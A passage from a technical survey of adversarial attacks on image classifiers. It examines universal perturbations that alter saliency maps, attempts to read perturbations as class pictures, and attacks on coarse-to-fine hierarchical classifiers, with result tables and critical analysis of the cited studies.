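
Ghorbani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through second derivatives. For a small δ, the gradient of a score S changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A weighted sum has H = 0, so its map never changes. They then work through a single non-linear unit, S = g(w·x), and find that the importance of each pixel changes by the relative amount

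(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

With δ = ε sign(w), this grows with the number of pixels. But the expression is the same for every pixel, so scaling the map to a total of 1 cancels it. This example therefore explains how the gradient can grow or shrink, but not how the attacks shift importance between pixels. Shifting importance requires a network with parts that have different weights and switch on and off separately, as in the two-pixel example.

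In the single-unit model, the direction that changes the map most is also the direction that changes the score most. The researchers compared these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in a deeper network and report that they can be at right angles. This could let an attacker change the map without changing the label.

### One perturbation for many maps

Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ask whether one pattern can do this for many images. They presented the work at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2023. Their objective is

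max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average of D(I(xᵢ), I(xᵢ + δ + Z)) over images xᵢ and noise Z

where D is the squared distance between two maps and Z is weak Gaussian noise. Without the noise, the search couldn't start. At δ = 0 the two maps are identical, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Their first method, UPI-Grad, performs gradient ascent on this average and scales the perturbation back to the budget after each step. The objective does not require the labels to stay the same.

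The second method, UPI-PCA, uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction that a set of vectors shares most. For each image, the researchers compute gᵢ, the gradient of D at a slightly noisy copy. A step of size cᵢ along δ then changes the map distance by roughly cᵢ(δ·gᵢ). They let every image have its own cᵢ, positive or negative, and subtract a penalty of λcᵢ²/2 to keep it small. The best choice is cᵢ = (δ·gᵢ)/λ, which gives a gain of

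(δ·gᵢ)² / (2λ)

For a given length, the δ with the largest total gain is the one that maximises Σᵢ (δ·gᵢ)². By definition, this is the first singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the gᵢ, so that vector is the natural candidate. The matrix resembles N, the matrix of boundary normals, but its rows are gradients of the map distance instead of normals.

To see why the square matters, suppose two gradients are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 0.5), which misses the horizontal direction that dominates both. The leading component is about (0.99, −0.17), and its dot products with the two gradients are 2.96 and −3.13. The opposite signs would be a serious problem in an attack on labels, but in an attack on maps any change counts as success. Close to an image, δ and −δ tend to change the map by similar amounts, so the main task is to find a shared direction.

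However, this symmetry is a problem for the paper's formal result, which first averages each image's gradient over the noise. If the map responds equally to z and −z, the gradients at those two points are opposites and the average is zero. The printed algorithm avoids this by using one draw of noise per batch and multiplying the gradients before averaging, so implementations should follow the algorithm.

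### How much did the universal perturbations change?

Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia ran their tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). They limited the perturbation to 1000/256 for Tiny-ImageNet and 100/256 for the other two, apparently measured in the ℓ2 norm on the 0–1 pixel scale. If the Tiny-ImageNet images are the usual 64 by 64 pixels, that limit allows a typical change of about 9 brightness levels per value on the 0–255 scale. The CIFAR-10 limit allows only about 1.8, which makes that test much stricter.

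The change in a map is measured as ‖I(x) − I(x + δ)‖₂ / ‖I(x)‖₂, where 0 means no change. The table gives averages for plain gradient maps. It includes one of the two UPI-PCA variants, which have similar scores.

| Perturbation | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNet, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same for all images | 0.407 | 0.665 | 0.274 | 0.485 |
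| Universal, aimed at labels | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.372 | 0.587 |
| Universal, UPI-PCA | 0.550 | 0.681 | 0.350 | 0.540 |
| Universal, UPI-Grad | 0.598 | 0.719 | 0.439 | 0.641 |
| Per-image, aimed at maps | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.590 | 0.710 |

For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, UPI-Grad's effect on the explanation maps is about halfway between that of random noise and that of the per-image attack. The universal perturbation designed to change labels already gets a third of the way, so targeting the maps adds only a little. UPI-PCA did worse than this label-changing perturbation in three of the four columns. Its derivation holds only for small steps, which may be why the leading component is only a good first guess.

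Targeting the map helped more with integrated gradients. On VGG-16 and Tiny-ImageNet, UPI-Grad scored 0.531, compared with 0.408 for the label-changing perturbation and 0.277 for noise.

The difference in fooling rates makes universal and per-image attacks harder to compare. On VGG-16 and Tiny-ImageNet, with gradient maps, the per-image attack changed 76.6% of the labels, while UPI-Grad changed 5.3% and UPI-PCA 5.6%. The paper defines a map as explaining whichever class the network predicts, so most of the per-image scores compare maps for two different classes. Ghorbani and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the label to stay the same. The true gap between universal and per-image manipulation could be smaller than the difference between their scores (0.598 and 0.777). The universal perturbations give clearer evidence that maps can change while labels stay the same.

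In one MNIST test on a small convolutional network, UPI-PCA scored 1.501, compared with 1.024 for the per-image attack and about 1.01 for noise. As with fooling rates, a universal perturbation can't beat the best per-image ones, so the per-image search must have failed to find them.

All these figures are averages, so they don't give the share of images whose maps changed substantially. Calculating that share, as the fooling rate does for changed predictions, would require a threshold for substantial change, and random noise should score below it. Such a threshold would be hard to choose for MobileNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where noise scores 0.665 and UPI-Grad 0.719.

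The evidence on cross-model transfer is also indirect. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia correlated the finished perturbations with one another and concluded that UPI-PCA generalises better than UPI-Grad. A direct test would add a perturbation computed for VGG-16 to images given to MobileNet and measure how much MobileNet's maps change.

### Changing the label and keeping the map

In the joint attack of Ning and colleagues, a perturbation v should change the label, f(x + v) ≠ f(x), and leave the map unchanged, I(x + v) = I(x). Someone who checks the map of a misclassified image would then see nothing unusual. In practice, the attack makes the difference between the maps small, but not necessarily zero.

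Two of the three attribution methods in the study are class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM. CAM applies to networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer and pass the averages to one final layer. The map for class c is

CAM_c(i, j) = Σₖ w_cᵏ Aᵏ(i, j)

where Aᵏ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and w_cᵏ is the final layer's weight from that feature map to class c. Grad-CAM's average gradient takes the place of that weight, so the method works for other designs as well. With V positions, it is

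w_cᵏ = (1/V) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c / ∂Aᵏ(i, j)

The third method, RTS, trains a separate network to produce the maps.

According to Ning and colleagues, the two goals conflict because a perturbation changes labels most effectively by altering the most informative parts of the image, which are also the parts a map highlights. A CAM example with four positions shows this conflict more precisely. The cat is at the first position, and a class's score is the average of its map.

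| Image | Cat map | Dog map | Label | Map for the label, scaled to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (6, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | cat | (1, 0, 0, 0.33) |
| Dog features added in a fixed place | (6, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 10, 1) | dog | (0.1, 0, 1, 0.1) |
| Dog features added on the cat | (6, 0, 0, 2) | (9, 0, 0, 3) | dog | (1, 0, 0, 0.33) |

The last row meets both goals, so they don't contradict each other. A per-image attacker can aim for that outcome in every photograph. A universal perturbation stays the same while the cat's position varies between photographs, so the second row is more likely, especially when the perturbation acts as a feature of its own. To reach the last row, the perturbation has to make the classifier read the cat's own features as "dog" wherever the cat is. Ning and colleagues also repeat an argument from ADV², a per-image attack with the same two goals,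 that both may be achievable because attribution methods usually capture only part of a classifier's behaviour.

### Is an overlap of 0.51 enough?

Preserving the maps reduced the fooling rate only slightly, if at all. With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 on ImageNet, the joint perturbations fooled ResNet18 on 77.4% to 85.0% of images, depending on the attribution method and the generator network. The original 2017 algorithm reached 77.6%, and the generator method GAP reached 79.9%. On DenseNet121, the joint perturbations reached 76.1% to 78.1%, slightly below the original algorithm's 78.4%.

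To compare two maps, the researchers turn each one into a black-and-white region and divide the area the regions share by the total area they cover together. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. The table gives the average score between the maps of clean and perturbed images for DenseNet121 on ImageNet.

| Perturbation | CAM | Grad-CAM | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
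| GAP | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Joint attack, U-Net generator | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Joint attack, ResNet generator | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The joint attack has the highest overlap in every column, so it preserves the maps better than attacks that ignore them. Ning and colleagues also claim that the maps are "perceptually indistinguishable from their benign counterparts", but the Grad-CAM numbers don't support this. Two equally large regions with an overlap of 0.51 share about 68% of their area, so about a third of the highlighted region has moved. With GAP, which isn't designed to preserve the map, the shared part is 63%.

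An average overlap of 0.51 could come from very different results. For a 224 by 224 image, DenseNet121's last layer has only 7 by 7 positions. If the highlighted region is a block of 3 by 3 positions and moves sideways by one, the overlap is exactly 0.5, and a person might not notice the shift. The average would also be about 0.5 if half the maps stayed identical and the other half did not overlap the originals at all. The images that kept their label, more than a fifth of the total, presumably raise the average. If their overlap were 0.8, the fooled images would average only about 0.43.

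How the maps are calculated may affect the scores more than the choice of attack does. DenseNet121 ends with the averaging step that CAM requires, so the gradient at every position is w_cᵏ/V, and the CAM and Grad-CAM formulas give the same map up to a constant factor. Yet the original algorithm's perturbation scores 0.52 with CAM and 0.36 with Grad-CAM, a larger gap than any improvement the joint attack makes over GAP. The code may treat negative values differently in the two methods or take the Grad-CAM features from another layer.

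The type of budget also affects Grad-CAM overlap. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the joint attack's overlap on DenseNet121 rose to 0.61, at a fooling rate of 78.9%. This rise is twice the gain over GAP in the main test, though Ning and colleagues describe the budget's effect as small.

The per-image experiments suggest that using one fixed pattern for every image makes the maps harder to preserve. Projected gradient descent, which doesn't try to preserve the map, fooled DenseNet121 on every image and still left a Grad-CAM overlap of 0.57. A per-image version of the joint attack reached 0.66. The ordinary per-image attack thus disturbed the maps less than the universal attack designed to preserve them, although the perturbations may have differed in size. This would fit the earlier finding that per-image perturbations leave most of a network's class scores close to those of the clean image.

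The claim holds up best for RTS on chest X-rays, which the network classifies as pneumonia or normal. The joint attack raised the overlap from 0.72 with the original algorithm to 0.85, with a fooling rate of 76.1%. At an overlap of 0.85, two regions of equal size share 92% of their area. Judging the other figures would require the overlap between the maps of a clean image and the same image with random noise, and between the maps of unrelated images. A test in which people try to pick out the perturbed maps would be best.

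### Could maps reveal perturbed images?

Ning and colleagues suggest that attribution maps could be used to detect ordinary universal perturbations, because these perturbations change the maps so much. But they did not test a detector, and their measure needs a clean copy of each image, which someone who receives a suspicious image does not have.

A defender could approximate the clean copy, for instance by compressing or denoising the image, and compare the maps before and after. Gradient maps would raise many false alarms, because harmless noise already replaces most of their highest-scoring pixels. Coarser maps such as Grad-CAM may be steadier. A defender who sees many images could also look for maps that all highlight the same places.

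An attacker who knows about the detector can use the joint attack, which raises Grad-CAM overlap from 0.36 to 0.51 and so removes only part of the detection signal. Detection is likely to be harder against per-image attackers, since Dombrowski and colleagues could make an explanation map resemble almost any target.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training gives sparser maps that are more stable under Gaussian noise, which should reduce false alarms. Adversarial training can also make the maps less stable relative to the network's output, but smoothing the feature maps during training restores that stability. Gaussian noise is a much weaker test than an attack aimed at the map. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) reports that CAM methods based on a single class's score can miss a perturbation that raises a rival class's score without changing the label. Its misleading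 maps come from a network trained to produce them, so they don't show what perturbing an image can do. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) pursues the idea of using explanations to detect adversarial examples.

A fair test of such a detector would set its alarm threshold using clean images and images with harmless noise, then count how many universally perturbed images it detects. The test would also have to include perturbations computed by an attacker who knows which maps the detector uses.

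## Can the perturbation itself be read as an explanation?

Some researchers use the perturbation itself as the explanation instead of attribution maps. A universal perturbation has to work whatever the photograph contains, so its pattern should mostly reflect the network, whereas a per-image perturbation also depends on the photograph. When magnified, a universal perturbation that pushes images towards "bird" often contains bird-like shapes. Such a pattern shows something the network responds to, but the evidence that the network uses the same thing to classify ordinary photographs is much weaker.

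### Which part of the pattern does the work?

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with targeted per-image ones. They computed both by projected gradient descent with the same budget, so the main difference was whether the pattern had to work on many images. They used a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad groups, such as birds, felines and trucks. The ℓ2 budget was 6 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or about 1,530 on the 0–255 scale.

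To find out which parts of a universal perturbation matter, they tested small pieces of it:

1. Cut out 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels, each about an eighth of the area of a 224 by 224 image.
2. Under the ℓ2 budget, scale all the patches up to the norm of the largest, so that none does better just by being stronger.
3. Add each patch on its own to the test images and measure targeted success.
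4. Compare the patches with the highest and lowest success by eye.

The most successful patches looked most like the target class, for instance by showing a bird's head. Park and colleagues call this property semantic locality. The pattern also held under an ℓ∞ budget, but the test did not include independent ratings of how much each patch resembled the class.

The recognisable patches also account for only part of the perturbation's success. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the least successful patches had about the same norm as the best ones. Blanking out these weaker patches made the whole perturbation less successful, and so did replacing them with copies of the best patches. The unrecognisable parts evidently help the rest, so looking only at the bird heads misses some of what the perturbation does.

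Some classes also give clearer pictures than others. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation sometimes failed for "bird" and "cat", and the resulting patterns did not look like either animal. For the full 1,000-class ImageNet, Park and colleagues chose to illustrate the classes with the clearest patterns, so their pictures show that recognisable patterns exist but not how common they are.

### What happens when the perturbation moves?

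For 256 test images, Park and colleagues shifted each perturbation in steps of four pixels, wrapping it around at the edges. After shifts of more than eight pixels, the per-image perturbations reached the target class only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. The universal perturbations still had some success after larger shifts.

Park and colleagues count this as a human-like property, since people recognise a bird wherever it appears in a picture. But their own appendix shows that it almost follows from universality. Let T be a shift and δ a universal perturbation. A shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so δ should work on it. Shifting the perturbed image back gives

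T⁻¹(T(x) + δ) = x + T⁻¹(δ)

If the network usually gives an image and its shifted copy the same label, the shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) works on the original image x. This argument doesn't depend on what δ looks like, so it would also apply to a meaningless texture. Universal and per-image perturbations do differ in their tolerance to shifts, but that tolerance isn't separate evidence that the pattern depicts a class.

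Two perturbations can contain the same motif and still be orthogonal if the motif is in different places. For example, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) contain the same pattern, and their inner product is zero. So the near-orthogonality of GoogLeNet's universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took as a sign of diversity, doesn't by itself show that their motifs differ. Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for one target produced similar-looking perturbations, and that a penalty meant to make them more diverse mostly rearranged the same motifs.

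### Do recognisable patterns carry more information?

If a universal perturbation depicts a bird, it might be expected to teach another network what birds look like. Park and colleagues tested this with a method that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2019:

1. Take a training photograph and choose a new class at random.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network predict the new class.
3. Relabel the photograph with that class, so that a dog with a "boat" perturbation becomes a training example of "boat".
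4. Train a new network on these examples, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The visible objects have no relation to the new labels, so most of what the new network learns must come from the perturbations. The table gives the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Images and budget | Trained on per-image perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
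|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, ℓ2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, ℓ∞ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The new network learned far more about real objects from perturbations that look like noise than from perturbations that look like the objects. Park and colleagues describe the useful signal in both kinds of perturbation as non-robust features, which help predict the class in ordinary images but which a small perturbation can reverse.

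The universal scores are so low that robust features alone might explain them. A small perturbation can slightly strengthen a visible, robust feature of the new class, and a network might learn from that. The researchers therefore replaced the random labels with a fixed rotation, so that all images of one class received the label of the next. A network that relied on visible features would then misclassify ordinary photographs. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 26.5% to 19.1% but stayed above chance, so robust features can't explain all of the signal.

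A lack of variety among the perturbations could also keep the scores low. If all the "bird" perturbations look alike, a new network can fit its training examples by detecting one pattern, without learning how real birds vary. This explanation remains possible even though adding more perturbations improved accuracy only slightly, because the extra ones may have been similar too.

Park and colleagues also varied the number of images for which a single perturbation had to work.

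| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The perturbations became clearly recognisable only when computed from about 64 images or more, by which point most of the signal was lost. Sharing one budget between images doesn't fully explain this loss, because a perturbation for one image with half the budget gave 76.6% accuracy, while one for two images with the full budget gave 57.1%. Computing each perturbation from similar images, all from a single narrow class such as terriers, raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 27.1%.

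Among images that fooled the original network, the universal perturbations also transferred to the target class less often than per-image perturbations did, both on a second ResNet-18 and on VGG16. This goes against the common observation that universal perturbations transfer better, although many transfer tests count any changed label, not only a change to the target class.

### Sending one class to another

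A perturbation for all images combines its effects on every class. Restricting the classes gives the researcher more control over what the pattern could reveal. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019), in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, look for a perturbation ρ that sends one source class to one target class:

P(C(I + ρ) = target) ≥ ζ for images I of the source class, with ‖ρ‖_p ≤ η

Here C is the classifier, ζ the required success rate and η the budget. Images of other classes should keep their labels, so half of each batch comes from the source class and half from the rest. With J as the classification loss, the algorithm computes the gradient

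½ [average of ∇J(source image, target) + δ × average of ∇J(other image, its own label)]

where the number δ scales the second part to about the same size as the first. A step against this gradient makes the target more likely for source images and the correct label more likely for the others. Running averages of the gradient and its square smooth the steps, and projection keeps the perturbation within the budget.

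The researchers tested ten source-target pairs, including ostrich to zebra and airship to school bus, on 50 unseen images per source class. The budgets were 15 for ℓ∞ and 4,500 for ℓ2, larger than the usual 10 and 2,000. Leakage in the table is the share of images from other classes that are also classified as the target class.

| Network | Success, ℓ∞ | Leakage, ℓ∞ | Success, ℓ2 | Leakage, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
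| VGG-16 | 80.6% | 29.9% | 87.4% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 31.1% | 89.8% | 38.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 71.0% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 45.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 86.4% | 37.1% | 90.2% | 56.0% |

The attack is only partly selective, since it also moves between a quarter and more than half of the other images to the target. This leakage rose further on all four networks when the researchers removed the second part of the gradient, while the success rate changed by about five percentage points at most. The attack was much more selective for face recognition. On the VGGFace network, it switched one person's identity to another's in 81.6% of images under the ℓ∞ budget, with 1.9% leakage. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is because faces fill most of each picture.

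They also removed the budget and ran the attack until it fooled the network on every test image of the source class. The resulting perturbations repeated visual features of the target class, such as parts of an ostrich. They used VGG-16 for the illustrations because its patterns were clearest, and noted that regularities are harder to see in more complex networks.

The size of an unbounded perturbation might also show how a network arranges its classes. On MobileNet-V2, getting 95% of school bus images classified as "space shuttle" took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 7,449, while the reverse took 4,679. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that "school bus" occupies a flat, spread-out region. These norms are weak evidence about a region's shape, because a shorter perturbation than the one the optimiser found may exist.

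### Fooling only a chosen set of classes

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, attack several classes at once without choosing a target. Their perturbation should cause errors in the chosen classes and leave the others alone. For an image of a chosen class, they minimise

max(0, z_c(x + δ) − max over i ≠ c of z_i(x + δ))

where δ is now the perturbation, z_i is the score for class i and c is the originally predicted class. This is the lead of class c over its closest rival, and the loss stops at zero once the lead has gone. For the remaining classes, the researchers minimise the ordinary classification loss, which protects the original labels. Each batch again contains equal numbers of both kinds of image.

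The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Each ImageNet attack targets a group of three related classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 15.

| Network and chosen classes | Chosen classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, first five CIFAR-10 classes | 81.5 | 10.2 |
| ResNet152, aircraft | 78.7 | 16.1 |
| ResNet50, sharks | 66.7 | 16.1 |
| VGG16, frogs | 46.0 | 19.5 |
| VGG16, space objects | 20.0 | 18.5 |

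The attack on space objects was hardly selective. *CD-UAP* doesn't explain these differences, but *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also reports that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to misclassify with a universal perturbation.

Without the protective loss, a perturbation made for a few classes also affects most of the others. On CIFAR-100, a perturbation computed from only five chosen classes cut their accuracy by 63.2 points and that of the other 95 classes by 53.7. With the protective loss, the drops were 48.8 and 17.3 points. One would expect the effect to spread this way if the classes' boundaries share directions.

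These perturbations show that a universal perturbation need not be a recognizable picture. Those for VGG networks looked like random noise, and those for ResNets had some structure, but it was "not interpretable by a human observer". Yet Akhtar and colleagues found their clearest pictures on VGG-16. The difference probably comes from the objective, because an attack that only drives images away from their correct labels has no particular class to depict.

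### Turning the attack into a picture of a class

Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, rewrite the label-universal objective to get clearer pictures. The perturbation no longer has a source class and doesn't need to spare any images. It has to send photographs of all kinds to the target class, together with one "seed" image that gets a different weight in the gradient. The procedure is:

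1. Take 255 random photographs and a seed, none of them from the target class. Take gradient steps that make the target more likely, within a budget of 10, until at least 80% get that label.
2. Pass the perturbation alone through the network's convolutional layers and average the final feature maps into one map.
3. Set the map to 5 where it is above an automatically chosen threshold and to 0 elsewhere. Enlarge it and multiply the perturbation by it.
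4. Continue the gradient steps, repeating the refinement every 50 steps up to 300.

At each step, the algorithm also checks whether reversing the perturbation works at least as well, and if so it keeps the reversed version. This makes the patterns more varied.

The main evidence is pictures from VGG-16, in which objects of the target class are easy to recognise. Different seeds gave different pictures of the same class. Akhtar and colleagues also report that other networks classified the patterns as the intended class with high confidence. They conclude that networks' internal features match human perception better than adversarial examples had suggested.

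The clean outlines come partly from the refinement, though. It erases every region that doesn't strongly activate the deep layers, but Park and colleagues found that unremarkable regions can contribute to the attack. The average in step 2 covers all the feature maps, so the mask isn't specific to the target class. The researchers chose the 80% threshold because it gave acceptably clear pictures. The refinement can only amplify what the gradient steps have already produced, but the result is still an edited version of the perturbation.

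The most realistic images required adversarial training. Akhtar and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet to generate 1,000 images. The network's average confidence in the intended class was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an earlier method by Santurkar and colleagues. These scores came from the same network that was attacked, so a higher score may only mean a stronger attack. Repairing photographs with missing regions is a better test, because the result can be compared with the original. The new method achieved a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the original, of 22.3 on this task, compared with 20.1 for the earlier method. The researchers say that ordinary networks would need a more sophisticated external mechanism for such tasks.

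### Do people recognise the patterns?

The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* says that this line of work demonstrates human-understandable patterns in perturbations. But researchers judged the universal patterns by eye, and Park and colleagues selected some of their examples for clarity. The measured recognition rate comes from per-image perturbations.

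Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they computed untargeted perturbations on 270 networks, using ten noisy copies per network, and averaged all 2,700. Twelve people looked at each averaged perturbation and chose one of the 20 classes. For one attack method, participants named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This figure excludes the highest and lowest scorer in each group of participants.

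The researchers tested perturbations from a single network on VGG-16 rather than on people, and its accuracy was 4.5% to 5.5%, about the same as guessing. On the averaged perturbations it reached 38% to 56%. So per-image perturbations can contain recognisable shapes too, hidden by noise that differs between networks. The contrast that Park and colleagues draw may therefore partly reflect what gets averaged. Averaging over networks removes the noise specific to each one, whereas a universal perturbation has to work across many different images.

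People also recognise different things in untargeted and targeted perturbations. An untargeted perturbation for a shark photograph contains a contrast-inverted shark, which weakens the real shark when added to the picture. A targeted universal perturbation for "shark" shows what the attack adds, so we can learn less from it about how the network uses real sharks.

### Does the network rely on what the pattern shows?

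A network can respond strongly to a feature that hardly matters in ordinary photographs. Suppose the lead of "bird" over all other classes is

10 × beak + sky − 8

where "beak" and "sky" measure how strongly each feature appears, and the attacker can raise one of them by 1.

| Image | Beak | Sky | Lead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in flight | 0.1 | 12 | 5 | bird |
| Same bird, beak removed | 0 | 12 | 4 | bird |
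| Same bird, sky removed | 0.1 | 0 | −7 | other |
| Car | 0 | 2 | −6 | other |
| Car with sky raised by 1 | 0 | 3 | −5 | other |
| Car with beak raised by 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | bird |

The best perturbation adds a beak because a unit of beak changes the score ten times as much as a unit of sky. However, this classifier recognises the bird by the sky. To learn what the classifier relies on, a researcher has to remove features from real photographs, as in the second and third rows.

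Menn and colleagues similarly separated the part of each perturbation on the object from the part on the background. With the same change per pixel, the object part lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while the background part lowered it only to between 61% and 69%. This is evidence that networks use the object itself, but it doesn't test whether they use the particular shapes in a universal perturbation.

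In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr report that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify images. If so, a perturbation along such a direction reveals something the network relies on. But according to Park and colleagues, the class-specific patterns in that study are unintelligible to people. Whether people can recognise a pattern, for example as a bird, therefore doesn't establish whether it matters for ordinary classification.

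The answer may also depend on how the network was trained. When Park and colleagues scaled up a "bird" perturbation computed for an ordinary network, it fooled ordinary networks more often but had no effect on an adversarially trained network at any scale they tried. A perturbation computed for the adversarially trained network did affect it, so that network wasn't immune to universal patterns in general. Networks apparently learn to use the faint bird shapes as cues in ordinary training and to ignore them in adversarial training.

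*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that an undefended ImageNet network assigned nearly all perturbed images to one wrong class, while adversarially trained networks spread them over many more classes. The paper recommends using defended networks to re-examine the claim that vulnerable directions are also important for correct predictions.

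## What attacks on hierarchical classifiers have been shown?

Researchers have fooled hierarchical classifiers with perturbations computed for one image at a time. Some of these attacks change the broad category, and others change only the narrow label within it. Changing the category usually takes a larger perturbation, but on networks without adversarial training, the best attacks changed the category of nearly every image.

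### Three ways to build a hierarchy

The literature uses the word "hierarchical" for three designs, which an attacker has to approach differently.

| Design | Source of the coarse label | How an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks in sequence | A network that scores only the broad categories | Raise a rival category's score in that network |
| One shared network with two outputs | A second list of scores, computed from the same hidden layers | Raise a rival category's score in the second list |
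| Flat classifier with grouped labels | A lookup of the category that contains the fine label | Raise one outside class above every class in the category |

The third design is a single-stage classifier with a lookup table attached. Suppose it gives a photograph the scores husky 10, malamute 9.8, beagle 9 and truck 3. An ordinary attack only has to close the gap of 0.2 between husky and malamute. To change the coarse label from "dog" to "vehicle", the attacker must raise "truck" above all three dogs. Lowering the husky score by 8 wouldn't help, because "malamute" would then have the highest score.

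When the two stages are separate networks, fooling either one changes the final label. The smallest perturbation that changes the label is therefore the smaller of the minimum perturbations needed to fool each stage alone.

In a shared network, the two outputs can also contradict each other. A perturbation might change the coarse output to "vehicle" while the fine output remains "bunting". Researchers who test this design have to decide whether that counts as a successful attack.

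### Convex programs and nested dichotomies

Atia and Alkhouri (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, express the search for a perturbation as a convex program, a minimisation problem in which any local minimum is also the global one. Network scores don't normally give such a problem, but they do if we replace each score with its linear approximation near the image, as DeepFool does. Take the bunting again, and suppose the attacker wants "jay" without disturbing the coarse label. The program is then

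minimise ‖δ‖ subject to

- jay score ≥ bunting score in the fine classifier
- bird score ≥ every other category's score in the coarse classifier

An example with two pixels shows how the second condition, keeping the coarse label, lengthens the shortest step. Let the lead of "bunting" over "jay" be 5 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, and the lead of "bird" over "vehicle" be 3 − 5δ₂. The shortest step that reduces the first lead to zero is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, but it makes the second lead −1, so the image goes to the vehicle classifier. Keeping the coarse label requires δ₂ to be at most 0.6. The shortest step that meets both conditions is about (0.87, 0.6), with length 1.05.

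The second condition matters only if the nearest coarse boundary is at least as close as the nearest fine one. Otherwise, the shortest step to the fine boundary is too short to reach the coarse one.

Atia and Alkhouri solve their programs with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a constrained problem into simpler ones and solves them in turn. They compare their attacks with attacks made for one-stage classifiers, measuring how much each reduces accuracy and how visible the perturbations are.

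A hierarchy can also have many more levels. *Building Ensembles of Adaptive Nested Dichotomies with Random-Pair Selection* (Leathart, Pfahringer and Frank, 2016) describes nested dichotomies, in which a two-way classifier divides the classes into two subsets, another divides each subset again, and so on until one class is left. With eight classes and even splits, every image passes through three decisions. Because the subsets never overlap, reversing any one of the three changes the final label, so an attacker can choose the easiest. *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, by Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues, cites an attack on such systems that Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia published in 2021.

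### Most ordinary attacks stay inside the category

An attack that can succeed with any wrong label tends to produce one similar to the correct label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that, in flat ImageNet classifiers, 90.6% of 62,887 successful adversarial images made from photographs of organisms were labeled as another organism. Choosing a wrong label at random would give about 41%, because 410 of the 1,000 classes are organisms. The difference is larger for domesticated animals, where 83.5% were labeled as another domesticated animal, compared with 12% by chance.

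Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same tendency on smaller images. They grouped the CIFAR-10 classes into two categories, animals (six classes) and vehicles (four), and used the standard 20 categories of five classes each for CIFAR-100. After an untargeted attack by projected gradient descent, 80% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CIFAR-100 were still in the correct category, compared with about 47% and 4% for random wrong labels. The shares were similar for the network's mistakes on clean images, at 84% and 34%.

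These rates make a classifier look safer than it is. The tests didn't reward the attacker for moving predictions out of the category, so the results don't show whether it could have.

### Forcing an error across categories

Ma and colleagues define a hierarchical adversarial example as an image that the network classifies correctly until a small perturbation moves it to a class in a different broad category. They study these examples because some errors matter more than others. For example, a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a car is more dangerous than one that mistakes a car for a bus.

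Their attack tries every class outside the correct category in turn:

1. Choose an outside class ŷ as the target, and start from the image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Take a step that makes ŷ more likely, x ← x − α sign(∇L(x, ŷ)), where L is the classification loss and α the step size. Then bring the perturbation back within the budget.
3. After a set number of steps, stop if the network predicts ŷ. Otherwise, start again with the next outside class.

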